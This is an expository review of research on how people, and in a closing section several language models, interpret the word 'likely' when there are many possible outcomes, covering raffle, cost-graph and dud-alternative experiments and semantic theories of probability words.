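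Participants also estimated the probability of the outcome they chose. In the first experiment, the chosen outcomes had occurred in about 30% of cases, but the estimates averaged 64%. With skewed distributions, 63 to 70% of people predicted the most frequent value and 12 to 16% predicted the median. The most frequent values had probabilities of 25% and 27%, but people's estimates averaged around 60%.

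Teigen and colleagues call this a double standard. When people choose which outcome to describe as "likely", they can pick one near the peak even if its probability is low. When they say what "likely" means as a number, they answer 60 to 70%, much as in any translation task. A listener who hasn't seen the speaker's graph has only the second standard to go on. In Study 2, a control group saw no graph and read only that experts considered costs of £90 to 120 million likely. On average, they put the probability at 71%, when it was 42%.

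In another of their 2023 experiments, Juanchich and colleagues tested whether people overestimate the probability because they read "2.5 hours" as "at least 2.5 hours". When a battery would "likely last for 2.5 hours", 70% of people took this to mean about 2.5 hours, 21% at least 2.5 hours and 9% at most 2.5 hours. Those who chose "about" still estimated the probability at 58%, not significantly less than the others. "About 2.5 hours" might include the neighbouring bars, but people also overestimated the probability when they wrote both ends of a range.

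That experiment with ranges shows most clearly where people's probability estimates go wrong. Participants first estimated the probability that a battery would last as long as they had predicted, and later how many of the batteries in the sample had done so. Those who had chosen only the most frequent interval were off by an average of about one percentage point on the count. But they overestimated the probability by 38 points for batteries and 40 points for jeans, because they didn't treat the frequency as the probability even though they had it available.

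The experiment also shows that people can use wide ranges. About a third of participants chose the entire distribution, and the ranges covered 69% of the batteries and 75% of the jeans on average, which is enough to fit the high-probability reading. But these averages include every word participants chose, and only about a quarter of those choices were "likely". They also combine people who chose the whole chart with people who chose a single bar.

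The inflated numbers could have several causes. Teigen and colleagues suggest that when people are asked for a probability, they reduce many outcomes to two, the one they named and everything else, and judge it as a yes-or-no event. Or people may distinguish the frequencies on the graph from an expert's personal confidence, and report the confidence. Juanchich and colleagues add that using the word "likely" could itself raise the number, because a person who has called an outcome likely may conclude that its probability must be 60 or 70%. They propose checking this by asking for the number first.

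The choice of word can't be the whole explanation, because the second group in Study 4a gave probabilities without first choosing between "likely" and "not likely" and still put the middle bar at 55% instead of 15%.

But this finding reintroduces the ambiguity that Budescu and Wallsten disagreed with Teigen about. People who believe the middle bar has a 55% chance might be following the high-probability reading but misjudging the probability.

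In Study 5, the same participants rated the word and estimated the probabilities, so their ratings can be compared with their estimates. In the infection scenario with the narrow central range, they gave the middle bar a probability of 42% on average and the upper tail 44%. Yet they agreed more strongly that the middle bar was likely, with ratings of 4.0 against 3.5. Something other than the believed probability must have raised the middle bar's rating. Inflated beliefs may still account for part of the effect in the other studies.

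The average estimates for the three ranges in Study 5 also added up to more than 100%, with totals between 126 and 155%. Only about a quarter of the participants gave numbers that added up to 100%. When people estimate the probability of one outcome at a time, their numbers may therefore be too high even if they rank the outcomes sensibly.

Most people judged such statements correct by their own standards. In the 2023 paper, 98% of people who could see the battery chart judged it correct to say that a battery was likely to last 2.5 hours, the most frequent value, and 92% accepted the matching statement about jeans. Only about a quarter approved of "very likely" for the maximum, so they weren't accepting every statement.

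*Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018), an independent study of geological hazards, also found the preference for extremes, regardless of how good people were with numbers. The 2022 studies of "likely" amounts appear to have no independent replication and no published critique. Teigen restated their main result in the 2025 lecture, but gave the share of people who called the narrow central range likely as 79% instead of 87.5%. Both figures are far from what the high-probability reading predicts, but they come from the same research group, and nearly all the participants were British, Irish or Norwegian.

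## Does an outcome seem likelier when its rivals are weak?

An outcome with a 25% chance might seem likely because it has more than an equal share, or because it compares well with its strongest rival. The cost graphs and exam questions could not separate these explanations, but a raffle can, because an experimenter can change how the rivals divide the remaining tickets while keeping the player's tickets, the total and the number of players the same.

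### Equal chances

When *n* outcomes are equally probable, each has a chance of only 1/*n*. Yet people in Teigen's experiments (1988, 2001), which Teigen and colleagues summarise, were willing to call such outcomes "probable" or say they had "a good chance". This is the equiprobability effect. Windschitl and Young (2001) add in *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty* that people often lose this optimism when the alternatives have unequal probabilities.

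Teigen's explanation is that people think about causes instead of shares. They ask whether something could bring the outcome about and whether anything would prevent it. A runner in the leading group needs only an extra inch to win, and nothing prevents a particular lottery number from coming up. Neither thought involves counting the other runners or numbers. The explanation works well when the chances are equal, but it gives no rule for how much less likely an outcome should seem when one rival pulls ahead.

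### The same 21 tickets

In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) tested unequal chances directly. Participants imagined a charity party where six guests, including themselves, had found a total of 88 raffle tickets for a $200 prize. Everyone read that they held 21 tickets, a 23.9% chance of winning. For half of the participants, the five rivals held 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets. For the other half, the rivals held 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5.

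Ninety-six people answered "How likely is it that you would win the prize?" on a scale of 11 verbal labels, from "impossible" (0) through "as likely as unlikely" (5) to "certain" (10). They averaged 6.1 when the rivals were evenly matched and 5.3 when one rival held 52 tickets. Another 96 people answered in steps of 10%, also scored from 0 to 10, and their averages in the two cases hardly differed, at 3.3 and 3.1. Windschitl and Wells call the shift in the verbal answers the alternative-outcomes effect, in which people feel more or less certain of an outcome depending on how the remaining probability is divided among its alternatives.

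Both versions had six players, so an equal share was 17% each time. The neutral point of 1/*n* that Budescu and Wallsten proposed therefore cannot explain the difference.

Errors in mental arithmetic might explain why an outcome seems likelier when its rivals are weak. Participants weren't told that there were 88 tickets, and they may have arrived at a smaller total when adding 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 than when adding a list that included 52. Windschitl and Wells call this the computational-error hypothesis. Participants' numerical answers stayed steady across the two lists, which counts against it, but people may add more carefully when they have to give a percentage. The next scenario therefore used numbers small enough to add easily. A girl named Katie takes a cookie without looking from a jar with two chocolate-chip cookies and seven others. The seven are either all oatmeal or all of different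 kinds.

| Scenario | Focal outcome | Rivals | Average in words | Average in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 21 of 88 tickets | 14, 13, 15, 12, 13 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| | | 52, 6, 2, 2, 5 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Cookie jar | 2 of 9 cookies | seven kinds, one of each | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| | | 7 oatmeal | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Classrooms | 30 of 50 rooms | 7, 5, 5, 3 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| | | 20 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

(The classroom scenario used 21-point scales, so its averages are not comparable with the others.)

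People thought chocolate chip was less likely when the other seven cookies were all oatmeal than when each was a different kind. This result also goes against the plausible intuition that an outcome seems likelier when it has fewer competitors.

In the classroom scenario, a teacher wants to know who cleaned a certain room, and people rate how likely it is that Randy did. Randy cleans 30 of the 50 rooms, so he is the best guess in both versions of the scenario. If people simply gave a bonus to the leading outcome, the ratings should have matched, but they were higher when the other 20 rooms were divided among four people. At 60%, Randy is also "likely" on the relative reading and on most versions of the high-probability reading. The rivals can therefore change how strongly people express a likelihood even where the two readings agree.

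The average rating of 6.1 in the raffle is close to "slightly likely", which is high for a 24% chance. But the 5.3 is also just above "as likely as unlikely", although one rival held more than twice as many tickets. The raffle players were rating their own luck, which may have made them hopeful. People rating the cookies had nothing to gain, and their average was near "slightly unlikely" even when chocolate chip was twice as common as any other kind. So weak rivals made the leading outcome seem likelier, but people did not always rate it as likely.

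### Do the words move and the numbers stay?

In all three scenarios, how the alternatives were divided had a statistically significant effect on the verbal answers but not on the numerical ones. This is limited evidence that the two effects differed, because one could fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it. When Windschitl and Wells compared the effects directly, the difference was significant only in the cookie scenario.

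Later experiments make the contrast more convincing, and it has a plausible explanation. In *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, Windschitl (2000) argues that asking people for a number reminds them of the rules of probability, which they then try to follow whether or not they know how. A verbal scale leaves more room for a first impression.

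In their numerical answers, the raffle players overestimated by seven to nine percentage points on average, but by almost the same amount in both versions. Inflated beliefs could therefore have raised all the verbal ratings, but the gap between 6.1 and 5.3 needs another explanation, such as a different use of the word.

Rival outcomes may change only how people use probability words, so Windschitl and Wells looked for effects on answers that didn't involve those words. They showed 152 people one of two weather maps that gave Sunbury, a coastal town in Georgia, a 27% chance of being hit by a hurricane. On one map, the remaining 73% was spread over six other stretches of coast, none above 17%. On the other, a single stretch had 70%. People rated how concerned they would be in Sunbury, averaging 7.0 out of 9 with the first map and 6.1 with the second. Both maps printed every percentage, so errors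 in addition cannot have caused the difference. But both groups were equally inclined to flee inland, averaging 7.3, and Windschitl and Wells had no firm explanation for that.

They also offered 80 people a free place in one of two $20 raffles, each with 25 places, so any one place had a 4% chance of winning. In one raffle, someone called "Kirk Way" had already taken seven places, and 52 people (65%) chose the other. Of those 52, 28 gave reasons that mentioned or strongly suggested a comparison with Way's chances. Nine of the 28 people who joined Way's raffle wrote that the chances were the same in both.

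People's choices and concern suggest that the rivals affect how certain they feel, not just the word they choose to describe it. They can feel this way while knowing the correct probability.

### Comparing with the strongest rival

Windschitl and Wells explain the effect by proposing that people quickly compare the focal outcome with each of its rivals and give the most weight to the comparison with the strongest one. Working out a probability properly takes more effort because people must first add up all the rivals.

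Windschitl and Young later put the two procedures into formulas. *F* is the strength of the focal outcome, such as its number of tickets, *A*₁ is the strength of the strongest rival, *A*₂ that of the next, and so on. The full calculation for a raffle with five rivals is

*F* / (*F* + *A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅),

and the shortcut is

*F* / (*F* + *A*₁).

For someone holding 21 tickets, the full calculation gives a 23.9% chance of winning in both versions of the party raffle. The shortcut gives 21/36, or 58%, when the strongest rival has 15 tickets, and 21/73, or 29%, when the strongest rival has 52. Windschitl and Young use the shortcut to predict which raffles people will feel better about, so it doesn't imply that anyone believes their chance of winning is 58%.

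The shortcut treats a question with many outcomes as if it had only two. It gives fault A a probability of 78%, which is what A would have with a single rival, and it would still give 78% if there were ninety rivals of that size.

Windschitl and Wells defend the shortcut as a sensible habit. In everyday life people seldom have a complete list of possibilities, and the strongest rival tends to come to mind first. They argue that expecting the focal outcome is unwise if this rival has far more evidence behind it, but may be reasonable if the rival has far less, "unless there are numerous alternative outcomes". The shortcut is therefore least reliable for questions with many possible answers.

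To test whether people focus on their strongest rival, Windschitl and Wells told participants that they held 30 raffle tickets and showed them how they ranked against four other players, but not how many tickets the others held. Participants could then choose the one player whose number they most wanted to know. Of the 137 who had a preference, 118 chose the rival with the most tickets, whether they themselves ranked first, third or last. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone trying to estimate the total would also learn a lot from the largest number.

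### Being ahead, or being far ahead

People might make the comparison by checking only whether the focal outcome ranks first. Windschitl and Young tested this by showing 96 psychology students drawings of raffles with six players and asking how they would feel "at a gut level" about their chances. The scale ran from 1 ("not good at all") to 9 ("very good"), so it measured a feeling about winning rather than the choice of a probability word. The table shows one of the five sets of four raffles, with the shortcut's result for comparison.

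| Own tickets | Rivals' tickets | Chance of winning | Shortcut | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 35% | 68% | 6.97 |
| 17 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8 | 29% | 65% | 6.67 |
| 17 | 16, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 29% | 52% | 5.79 |
| 17 | 32, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 29% | 35% | 4.67 |

The player's chance is the same in the last three rows, but the rating falls by two points. Across all five sets, the average rating was 6.72 when the player was far ahead of every rival, 6.00 when one rival was close behind, and 5.29 when one rival was ahead. Losing first place lowered the rating no more than losing most of the lead did, so the rating depended on the player's margin over the strongest rival rather than on rank.

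The split of tickets among rivals also affected ratings more than the chance of winning did. When Windschitl and Young added tickets to the weaker rivals, the chance fell by nine percentage points on average, but the rating dropped by only 0.3 points. Moving tickets from one rival to another could lower the rating by 1.4 points without changing the chance. Most participants (84%) gave higher ratings when they were far ahead than when one rival was in front. The position of the strongest rival in the drawing made no difference.

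In another experiment, 72 students held few tickets, with chances of winning between 9% and 20%. Their average rating was still slightly lower when extra tickets went to the strongest rival (3.26) than when the other rivals shared them (3.54). The true probability predicted the ratings better than the shortcut did. It accounted for 91% of the variation between raffles, compared with 60% for the shortcut. In the first experiment, by contrast, the shortcut accounted for 82% and the true probability for 39%. Windschitl and Young suggest that people in a weak position may weigh up their chances more carefully. They designed the raffles to expose the shortcut, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often people use it elsewhere.

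Among a further 72 students, giving extra tickets to the strongest rival lowered the rating by 1.07 points. Giving the same tickets to the second-strongest rival lowered it by only 0.41, and spreading them over the four weakest had no significant effect. The difference between the two strongest rivals helped to rule out two other explanations. People might look only at the three strongest rivals, or they might simply notice extra tickets more in one pile than in several. In either case, the extra tickets should have lowered the rating equally whichever of the two strongest rivals received them.

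### Adding rivals with no real chance

Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, found that adding a few hopeless rivals, which they call "duds", often makes the focal outcome seem more likely. By the rules of probability, adding duds can only lower the outcome's chance or leave it unchanged. If only the strongest rival affected people's judgments, the duds would make no difference.

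In their first experiment, 44 students read about surveys, such as one that asked American children to pick their favourite dinner. Some students saw only pizza and hamburger as options, and others also saw two duds, eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. The students then rated how likely it was that pizza had come first, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 11 ("extremely likely"). Over ten such questions, the average rating was 8.55 without duds and 9.37 with them.

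Students might only have stretched the scale to fit the longer list. A dollar means the same whatever the options are, so Windschitl and Chambers asked others to make an imaginary bet of up to $5. The average bet rose from $3.36 without duds to $3.77 with them. But students who gave percentages answered 67% without duds and 69% with them, not a significant difference. The pattern held for questions of fact, such as which of several cities lies on the Mediterranean, with Naples as the focal answer, Cairo as a plausible rival, and Cape Town and Jakarta as duds. For 18 such questions, the verbal rating rose from 7.31 to 8.07 and the bet from $2.92 to $3.28, while the percentages again stayed about the same.

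Raffles allow a stricter test because the true chances are known. A player with 39 tickets has a 56% chance of winning against a single rival with 31. Adding two players with 2 and 3 tickets lowers that chance to 52%, but the average feeling about winning rose from 6.23 to 6.81 on the nine-point scale. Over eight such sets, the average rating rose from 6.09 to 6.46. When the added players were slightly stronger, the average chance fell from about 55% to 39%, but the rating of 5.90 was not significantly different from the rating without them. The shortcut predicts this small reaction to a large loss because the strongest rival had not changed.

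The rise caused by duds needs a further explanation. Windschitl and Chambers think that each dud adds a comparison that the focal outcome wins easily, which makes the evidence for it look stronger. In support, they found that students thought typical American children liked pizza more, "compared to all dinner foods", after reading a list that included the duds. If people instead averaged the strength of the rivals, duds would bring the average down, but the stronger newcomers should then have raised the ratings too. A mixture of averaging and adding could still explain the raffle results, and so could a neutral point of 1/*n*, which falls from a half to a quarter when two players become four, but neither explains why students thought the children liked pizza more.

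The final experiment asked 193 students to answer as accurately as they could. Students who gave percentages at their own pace lowered their estimates by 3.8 points when duds joined the raffle, close to the true drop of about 5 points. Students who had three seconds to look and answered on a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely" raised theirs by 4.0 points out of 100. Estimates did not change significantly among students who gave percentages under time pressure or used the verbal scale without it. The effect therefore depends on how people answer and how much time they have.

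Naming more alternatives can also make an outcome seem less likely. People give less weight to "a runner from Africa will win the Boston Marathon" than they give in total to wins by runners from Kenya, Ethiopia, South Africa and other African countries. Naming the countries reminds them of runners they had overlooked, so a win by someone from elsewhere seems less likely. Windschitl and Young suggested that a raffle or a cookie jar is different because every alternative is already in view, so memory plays no part, but they had not tested this explanation. A list of possible faults could make a given fault seem less likely if it reminds the operator of serious alternatives, or more likely if it only adds implausible ones.

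### Fixing the probability and varying the rivals

These experiments suggest a general way to test any probability word, which is to keep one outcome's probability fixed, vary only the alternatives, and see whether the word changes. The ten faults as first described can serve as one version of the test. In the other version, fault A still has a probability of 28%, but fault B has 64% and the remaining eight have 1% each.

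Someone who uses the high-probability reading will not call fault A "likely" in either version. A person who judges by a neutral point of 10% will also refuse in both versions if they require much more than 28%, and will accept in both if they require less. The answer changes only on the relative reading, from "likely" in the first version to "not likely" in the second. An intermediate version, with fault B at 26% and the other eight at 5.75% each, would show whether fault A must be well ahead or just ahead.

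The earlier experiments show what else to control. The number of faults should stay the same, because adding even very unlikely ones can change the answer. Every probability should be visible, so that nobody has to add them up. As in other which-outcome tasks, people should be free to answer "not likely". A separate group should give percentages for the same faults. If their estimates for fault A also fall when fault B becomes stronger, the change in wording may reflect a change in how probable people think fault A is. If their estimates stay the same but the wording changes, a change in belief is a much less plausible explanation.

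## Is the relative reading part of the word's meaning or a mistake?

People in these experiments often called an outcome "likely" when its probability was only 15 or 20%. They may have been using a sense of the word that the official scales leave out, stretching its meaning to give a useful answer, or misjudging the probability. These explanations are easier to compare with exact rules for when an outcome counts as "likely", and there are four main candidate rules.

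| Rule | An outcome *A* is "likely" if |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | *P*(*A*) > 0.5 |
| Context threshold | *P*(*A*) > *θ*, where *θ* depends on the situation (in one version, *θ* = 1/*n*) |
| Strongest rival | *P*(*A*) > *P*(*B*), where *B* is the most probable rival |
| Typicality | *P*(*A*)/*m* ≥ *t* × *P*(mode), where *A* covers *m* separate outcomes and *t* is a fraction such as 0.7 |

The fixed threshold is the most lenient version of the high-probability reading, and it is common in formal work. Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, define "probably *A*" as "*A* is more likely than not". Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021), in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, use the same cut-off for "likely". With a context threshold, "likely" works like "tall". A height that is tall for a jockey is short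 for a basketball player, and 28% may be high for one of ten possible faults but low for one of two. Teigen and colleagues describe typicality as closeness to the centre of a distribution. The formula in the table is one way to make that exact, by comparing the average height of the bars in *A* with the tallest bar.

### Three results that separate the rules

Three of the earlier findings are enough to tell the rules apart. The table shows which rules predict each one.

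| Rule | 21 of 88 tickets seem likelier against weak rivals | Russia, at 20%, is "likely" although the UK has 25% | The middle cost bar (15%) is "likely" more often than the lower tail (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | No | No | No |
| 1/*n* | No | Yes | No |
| Strongest rival | Yes | No | No |
| Typicality, *t* = 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 1/*n* rule can't explain the raffle because the number of players stays the same, and so does the threshold. Other context-dependent thresholds could change with how probable the rival outcomes are, but none can explain the cost graph, because any threshold low enough for the middle bar to count as likely at 15% would also make the tail likely at 17%.

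The strongest-rival rule also fits the cost graph poorly. If the rivals are the other ranges in the question, the middle bar is less probable than all of them. If the rivals are single bars, the tail too is more probable than its strongest rival, because its 17% is more than any single bar has.

Typicality predicts all three results correctly. The player with 21 tickets has the most in one raffle and only 40% as many as the leader in the other. Russia has 80% of the UK's share, while the bars in the lower tail average less than a third of the peak. The raffle result is weaker support than the others, though, because the players rated their chances on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting the word "likely".

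Typicality still can't be the whole rule. Costs above £80 million make up 83% of the distribution, and Teigen and colleagues count them as likely in every sense, even though the bars in that range average only 61% of the peak. Total probability must therefore matter too. Adding very unlikely alternatives also made the leading outcome seem more likely, although it didn't change the peak. And a rule based only on the graph can't explain why 72% of the Norwegian students called the upper tail "probable" while only 44% said the same of the lower one, since the two tails were almost mirror images.

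### "Likely" as an adjective like "tall"

The context threshold has the most developed theory. Seth Yalcin, a philosopher, and Daniel Lassiter, a linguist, proposed that "likely" means an outcome ranks above some standard on a scale of probability, and that the standard varies with context. In his 2011 dissertation, *Measurement and Modality*, Lassiter argues that such a scale also explains why the word is sensitive to the alternatives.

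Klecha, in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, objects to Lassiter's scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and includes both ends. The objection relies on the linguist Christopher Kennedy's theory that the ends of an adjective's scale determine its standard. The scale for "full" has a maximum, so a full cup is totally full, while the scale for "tall" has none, so its standard comes from context. On this theory, an adjective with a scale like Lassiter's should not take its standard from context.

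Klecha concludes that the scale for "likely" approaches 0 and 1 without including them, which would explain why it sounds odd to say that a politician's re-election is more likely than 2 + 2 = 5. Klecha's evidence is that English speakers say "completely full" and "half full" but not "completely likely" or "half likely". Klecha treats the percentage in "70% likely" as a unit of measurement, like the metres in "two metres tall", rather than as a counterexample. Such phrases are also rare. A search of spoken American English found "percent likely" twice among 8,402 uses of "likely".

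The objection does not rule out a threshold set by context. On Kennedy's theory, the lack of end points on a scale is what lets context set the standard, and Klecha agrees that context sets the standard for "likely".

Neither Lassiter's scale nor Klecha's determines how high the threshold should be with ten outcomes. *Talking about probability* answers this by asking which threshold would be most useful to speakers and listeners. In its model, a speaker believes that *A* has probability *p* and can either say "*A* is probable" or stay silent. The listener knows only the number of outcomes, *n*, and the threshold *θ* that speakers use. On average, the listener's belief in *A* will then be

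1/*n* after silence, and *θ* + (1 − *θ*)/*n* after "*A* is probable".

The exchange succeeds fully if the listener's belief is at least *p*. Otherwise the speaker loses the square of the shortfall. A threshold that is too low makes the word weak, so listeners underestimate very probable outcomes, while one that is too high forces speakers to stay silent about fairly probable outcomes. The best threshold minimizes the average loss over all the beliefs a speaker might have.

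Solving the equations gives a best threshold of about 63% for two outcomes, 47% for three, 31% for five and 17% for ten. The threshold for two outcomes is close to where the official scales put "likely". With ten outcomes, fault A's 28% is well above the threshold. One rule can therefore produce the high-probability reading for yes-or-no questions and something much like the relative reading for questions with many outcomes.

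*Talking about probability* also reports an experiment with 425 online participants. In an imaginary game show, two to five candidates earned balls with their names on them, and the host picked the winner by drawing one of 100 balls. Participants judged whether "The winner is probably candidate A" was true. When candidate A had 40 balls, participants accepted the sentence more often if there were more candidates. A version of the model in which speakers only tend towards the best threshold correlated with the answers at 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the 1/*n* rule.

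But candidate A's rivals always had equal numbers of balls, or as near as rounding allowed. With equal rivals, *A* exceeds 1/*n* exactly when it exceeds every rival, so the experiment can't distinguish those two rules. The model's thresholds are also hard to distinguish from a comparison with rivals. At the best threshold, *A* is 1.7 to 1.8 times as probable as each equal rival, for any number of outcomes from two to ten. A rule that required a lead of that size would fit almost as well. It would also predict a difference between the two six-player raffles, which the model can't do because its threshold depends only on *n*.

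### What should follow from "likely"?

Logicians test a definition by checking which inferences it allows. Holliday and Icard list 13 patterns that speakers should accept and three that they should reject, most of them from Yalcin. The fixed threshold passes every test. Two of the patterns are awkward for the relative reading:

- If *A* is probable, then not-*A* is not probable.
- If *B* is at least as likely as *A*, and *A* is probable, then *B* is probable.

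A threshold of 17% breaks the pattern about not-*A*, because fault A has a 28% chance and "not fault A" has 72%, so both would be likely. A defender of the relative reading can reply that "Is it fault A or not?" is a different question with only two answers, which raises the threshold back to 63%. On this view, fault A is likely when the question is "Which fault is it?" but unlikely when the question is "Is it fault A or not?"

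Every threshold is consistent with the pattern about *A* and *B*, but people's answers are not. The lower tail of the cost graph was more probable than the middle bar, but far fewer people called it likely. Either the pattern doesn't hold for "likely" when there are many outcomes, or people misjudged the probabilities. Misjudgment probably isn't the full explanation, because in the infection scenario people's ratings did not follow their own estimates.

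An older theory, by the linguist Angelika Kratzer, ranks possibilities by how normal they are, without using probabilities. Santorio and Romoli (2017) explain in *Probability and implicatures* that, on this theory, "likely *A*" is true if every possibility without *A* ranks below some possibility with *A*. If each fault is one possibility and the ranking follows probability, "likely fault A" is true, because fault A outranks each of the other nine. The theory never adds the rivals together, much like the shortcut that raffle players seem to use.

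Kratzer's theory gives a plainly wrong result for comparisons. Fault A is at least as likely as each of the other nine faults, so the theory implies that it is at least as likely as "one of the other nine", although the chances are 28% and 72%. Yalcin used problems like this one to argue for a theory based on probabilities instead. The argument is strong for "at least as likely as" but applies less to plain "likely", because a speaker can call fault A likely and still agree that the cause is more likely to be one of the other nine.

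### Good guesses

Philosophers have found a similar pattern in how people guess. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine a student, Latif, who will choose between four law schools. The chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. If someone asks where Latif will go, "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it has a 62% chance of being right. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, although at 70% it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" at 68%.

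Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between being right and being specific. Replacing Stanford with Harvard improves the guess "Yale or Stanford", because the new guess excludes just as many schools and its probability rises from 58% to 68%. So a good guess that includes one school also includes every school that is more probable. They take this condition from the philosopher Ben Holguín, who argues that people's beliefs are their best guesses. A probability threshold can't replace the condition, because a threshold low enough to allow "Yale" at 38% would also allow "Harvard or Stanford" at 50%.

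The tails of the cost graph fail Holguín's condition because they leave out the taller bars in the middle. This explains why people resist calling a tail "likely" even when it contains more of the distribution than the centre. Dorst and Mandelkern also treat "What do you think's likely to happen?" as one way of asking for a guess.

But "likely" doesn't just mean "my guess is", because 79% of people called Russia likely in the exam question, even though "Russia" is a poor guess when the UK is more probable. Their answers make more sense if a likely outcome is one that belongs to a good guess, as Russia belongs to "the UK or Russia". The length of the guess has to be limited, because a guess that names all eight countries also meets Holguín's condition.

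The size of a lead also seems to matter less for whether a guess is good than for how good a chance feels. In *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025), one horse has a 40% chance of winning a race and another has 38%, and naming the first is still a good guess. In Windschitl and Young's raffles, by contrast, players with the same chance of winning felt better about that chance when they were far ahead of every rival than when one rival was close behind.

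Teague (2024), in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, points out that a best guess can also conflict with the best answer to a yes-or-no question. If the best answer to "Which fault is it?" is fault A, then the best answer to "Is it fault A?" should apparently be yes. But if fault A has a probability of 28%, the best answer is no. Teague argues that a familiar explanation, that the context changes between the questions, doesn't solve the puzzle. Dorst and Mandelkern observe that someone who has just guessed "Yale" will naturally answer yes to "So, do you think he'll go to Yale?", presumably because they are still answering the original question. An operator who asks "So you think it's fault A?" may therefore get a yes that only repeats the original guess.

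### Meaning or use?

Merriam-Webster defines "likely" as "having a high chance of occurring or being true". Teigen and colleagues treat this as the literal meaning and attribute the relative reading to how people use the word in conversation.

The simplest explanation of this sort is that speakers prefer an informative range to a safe one. In 2023 experiments, Juanchich and colleagues found that people judged predictions of the most frequent value to be the most useful, and predictions of extreme values more interesting. But usefulness only explains why a speaker would mention a narrow range, not why the speaker would call it "likely" when "most likely" or "possible" would be just as informative and also true.

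Conversational inferences also tend to add to a literal meaning without overturning it. Santorio and Romoli give the example "We will hire Mary or Sue", which suggests that the speaker won't hire both. If "likely" literally means "above 50%", calling a 15% bar likely is false, and an added suggestion can't make it true. Teigen and colleagues compare "likely" to numbers, since "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200". But that reading departs much less from the literal meaning than using "likely" for 15% would.

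Negation is another test, because such inferences usually disappear in negative sentences. If the literal meaning is "above 50%", then "It is not likely that the cost will be £100–110 million" should sound true. When people had to choose between "likely" and "not likely" for that range, 87.5% chose "likely". This counts against a fixed literal threshold, but a better test would ask people whether they agree with the negative sentence on its own.

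Teigen and colleagues reject the possibility that "likely" is just short for "most likely", arguing that few people distinguished between the two phrases when they saw both. Their figures are less clear, since 59% of participants gave "likely" the wider range. The answers about Russia are better evidence against the possibility, because Russia was the second most frequent country and so could not be the most likely one.

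Representativeness fits the cost graphs better than informativeness does. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term for judging a case by how well it matches the whole it comes from. It explains why people accept both wide and narrow ranges around the centre and reject the tails. Critics find the term too vague to explain much. Teigen and colleagues reply that it has a definite meaning for amounts, which is a central value that sums up the distribution. But raffle players and countries have no central value, so the reply doesn't work for them.

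### The case for calling it an error

The simplest alternative is that people use "likely" for high probabilities but misjudge them. If they believed the middle cost bar had a 55% chance, that one mistake would explain both the word and the number. Their estimates for ranges covering every outcome also added up to well over 100%, so some of those numbers must be wrong.

Sums above 100% also occur in other tasks. Teigen and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people broke the additivity rule for several outcomes unless the researchers told them to follow it. The sums are therefore weak evidence about "likely" in particular, though being common doesn't make them correct.

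The raffles are a stronger reply, because a dominant rival lowered people's verbal ratings but hardly changed their percentages.

If the relative reading were an error of reasoning, it should also be less common among educated people. In Study 2, highly educated participants were especially likely to choose only the middle bar, which counts against the error explanation. In Study 3B, however, they chose somewhat wider ranges than other participants.

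The inflated numbers are harder to defend. In some studies, participants may have been reporting the experts' confidence, but Study 4a, which produced the 55% figure, asked for their own opinion. Participants in that study may also have switched to a yes-or-no frame, but that only describes how the mistake might arise.

Narrow ranges are easier to defend. The ranges people give for uncertain amounts are usually too narrow, a finding Dorst and Mandelkern discuss in an essay on overconfidence. Other ways of asking about people's confidence give different results, which would be surprising if people were simply overconfident. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that asking for a range encourages people to give up some accuracy for a more informative answer. Someone who says that costs of £100–110 million are "likely" may be making the same trade.

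Someone asked for a percentage can't make that trade. A person who believed the 55% would bet at even odds that the project would cost between £100 million and £110 million, and would lose 85 times in 100.

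## What numbers do language models attach to probability words?

When researchers ask language models what percentage "likely" stands for, the average answers mostly fall between 65% and 80%, near the human average of about 70%. Petridis and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 19 models. Eleven were OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and three were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The others were two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and small open models from Meta (Llama 3 8B), Mistral (Mistral 7B) and Alibaba (Qwen 14B).

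### Nineteen models and a human benchmark

On average, the models ranked the 11 expressions in the same order as the people in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. They also gave almost the same values as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, including "likely" and "probable", the models' averages were somewhat higher.

Adding a word's average to its opposite's gives an idea of how much higher the numbers are. If the two words divide the scale between them, as the probabilities of two outcomes must when no others are possible, their averages sum to 100%.

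| Pair | Sum for the 19 models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| "impossible" and "certain" | 99.9% | 98% |
| "very unlikely" and "very likely" | 95.7% | 93% |
| "improbable" and "probable" | 91.3% | 84% |
| "unlikely" and "likely" | 95.7% | 85% |

In every row, the models' sums are closer to 100% than people's. In the last two rows, they exceed the human sums by about 7 and 11 points, an average of roughly 4.5 points for each of the four words. The models' numbers for "likely" and "probable" exceed the human ones by less than their numbers for the opposite words do, so the average difference for "likely" and "probable" must be below 4.5 points. The sum of "unlikely" and "likely" also varied between models, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

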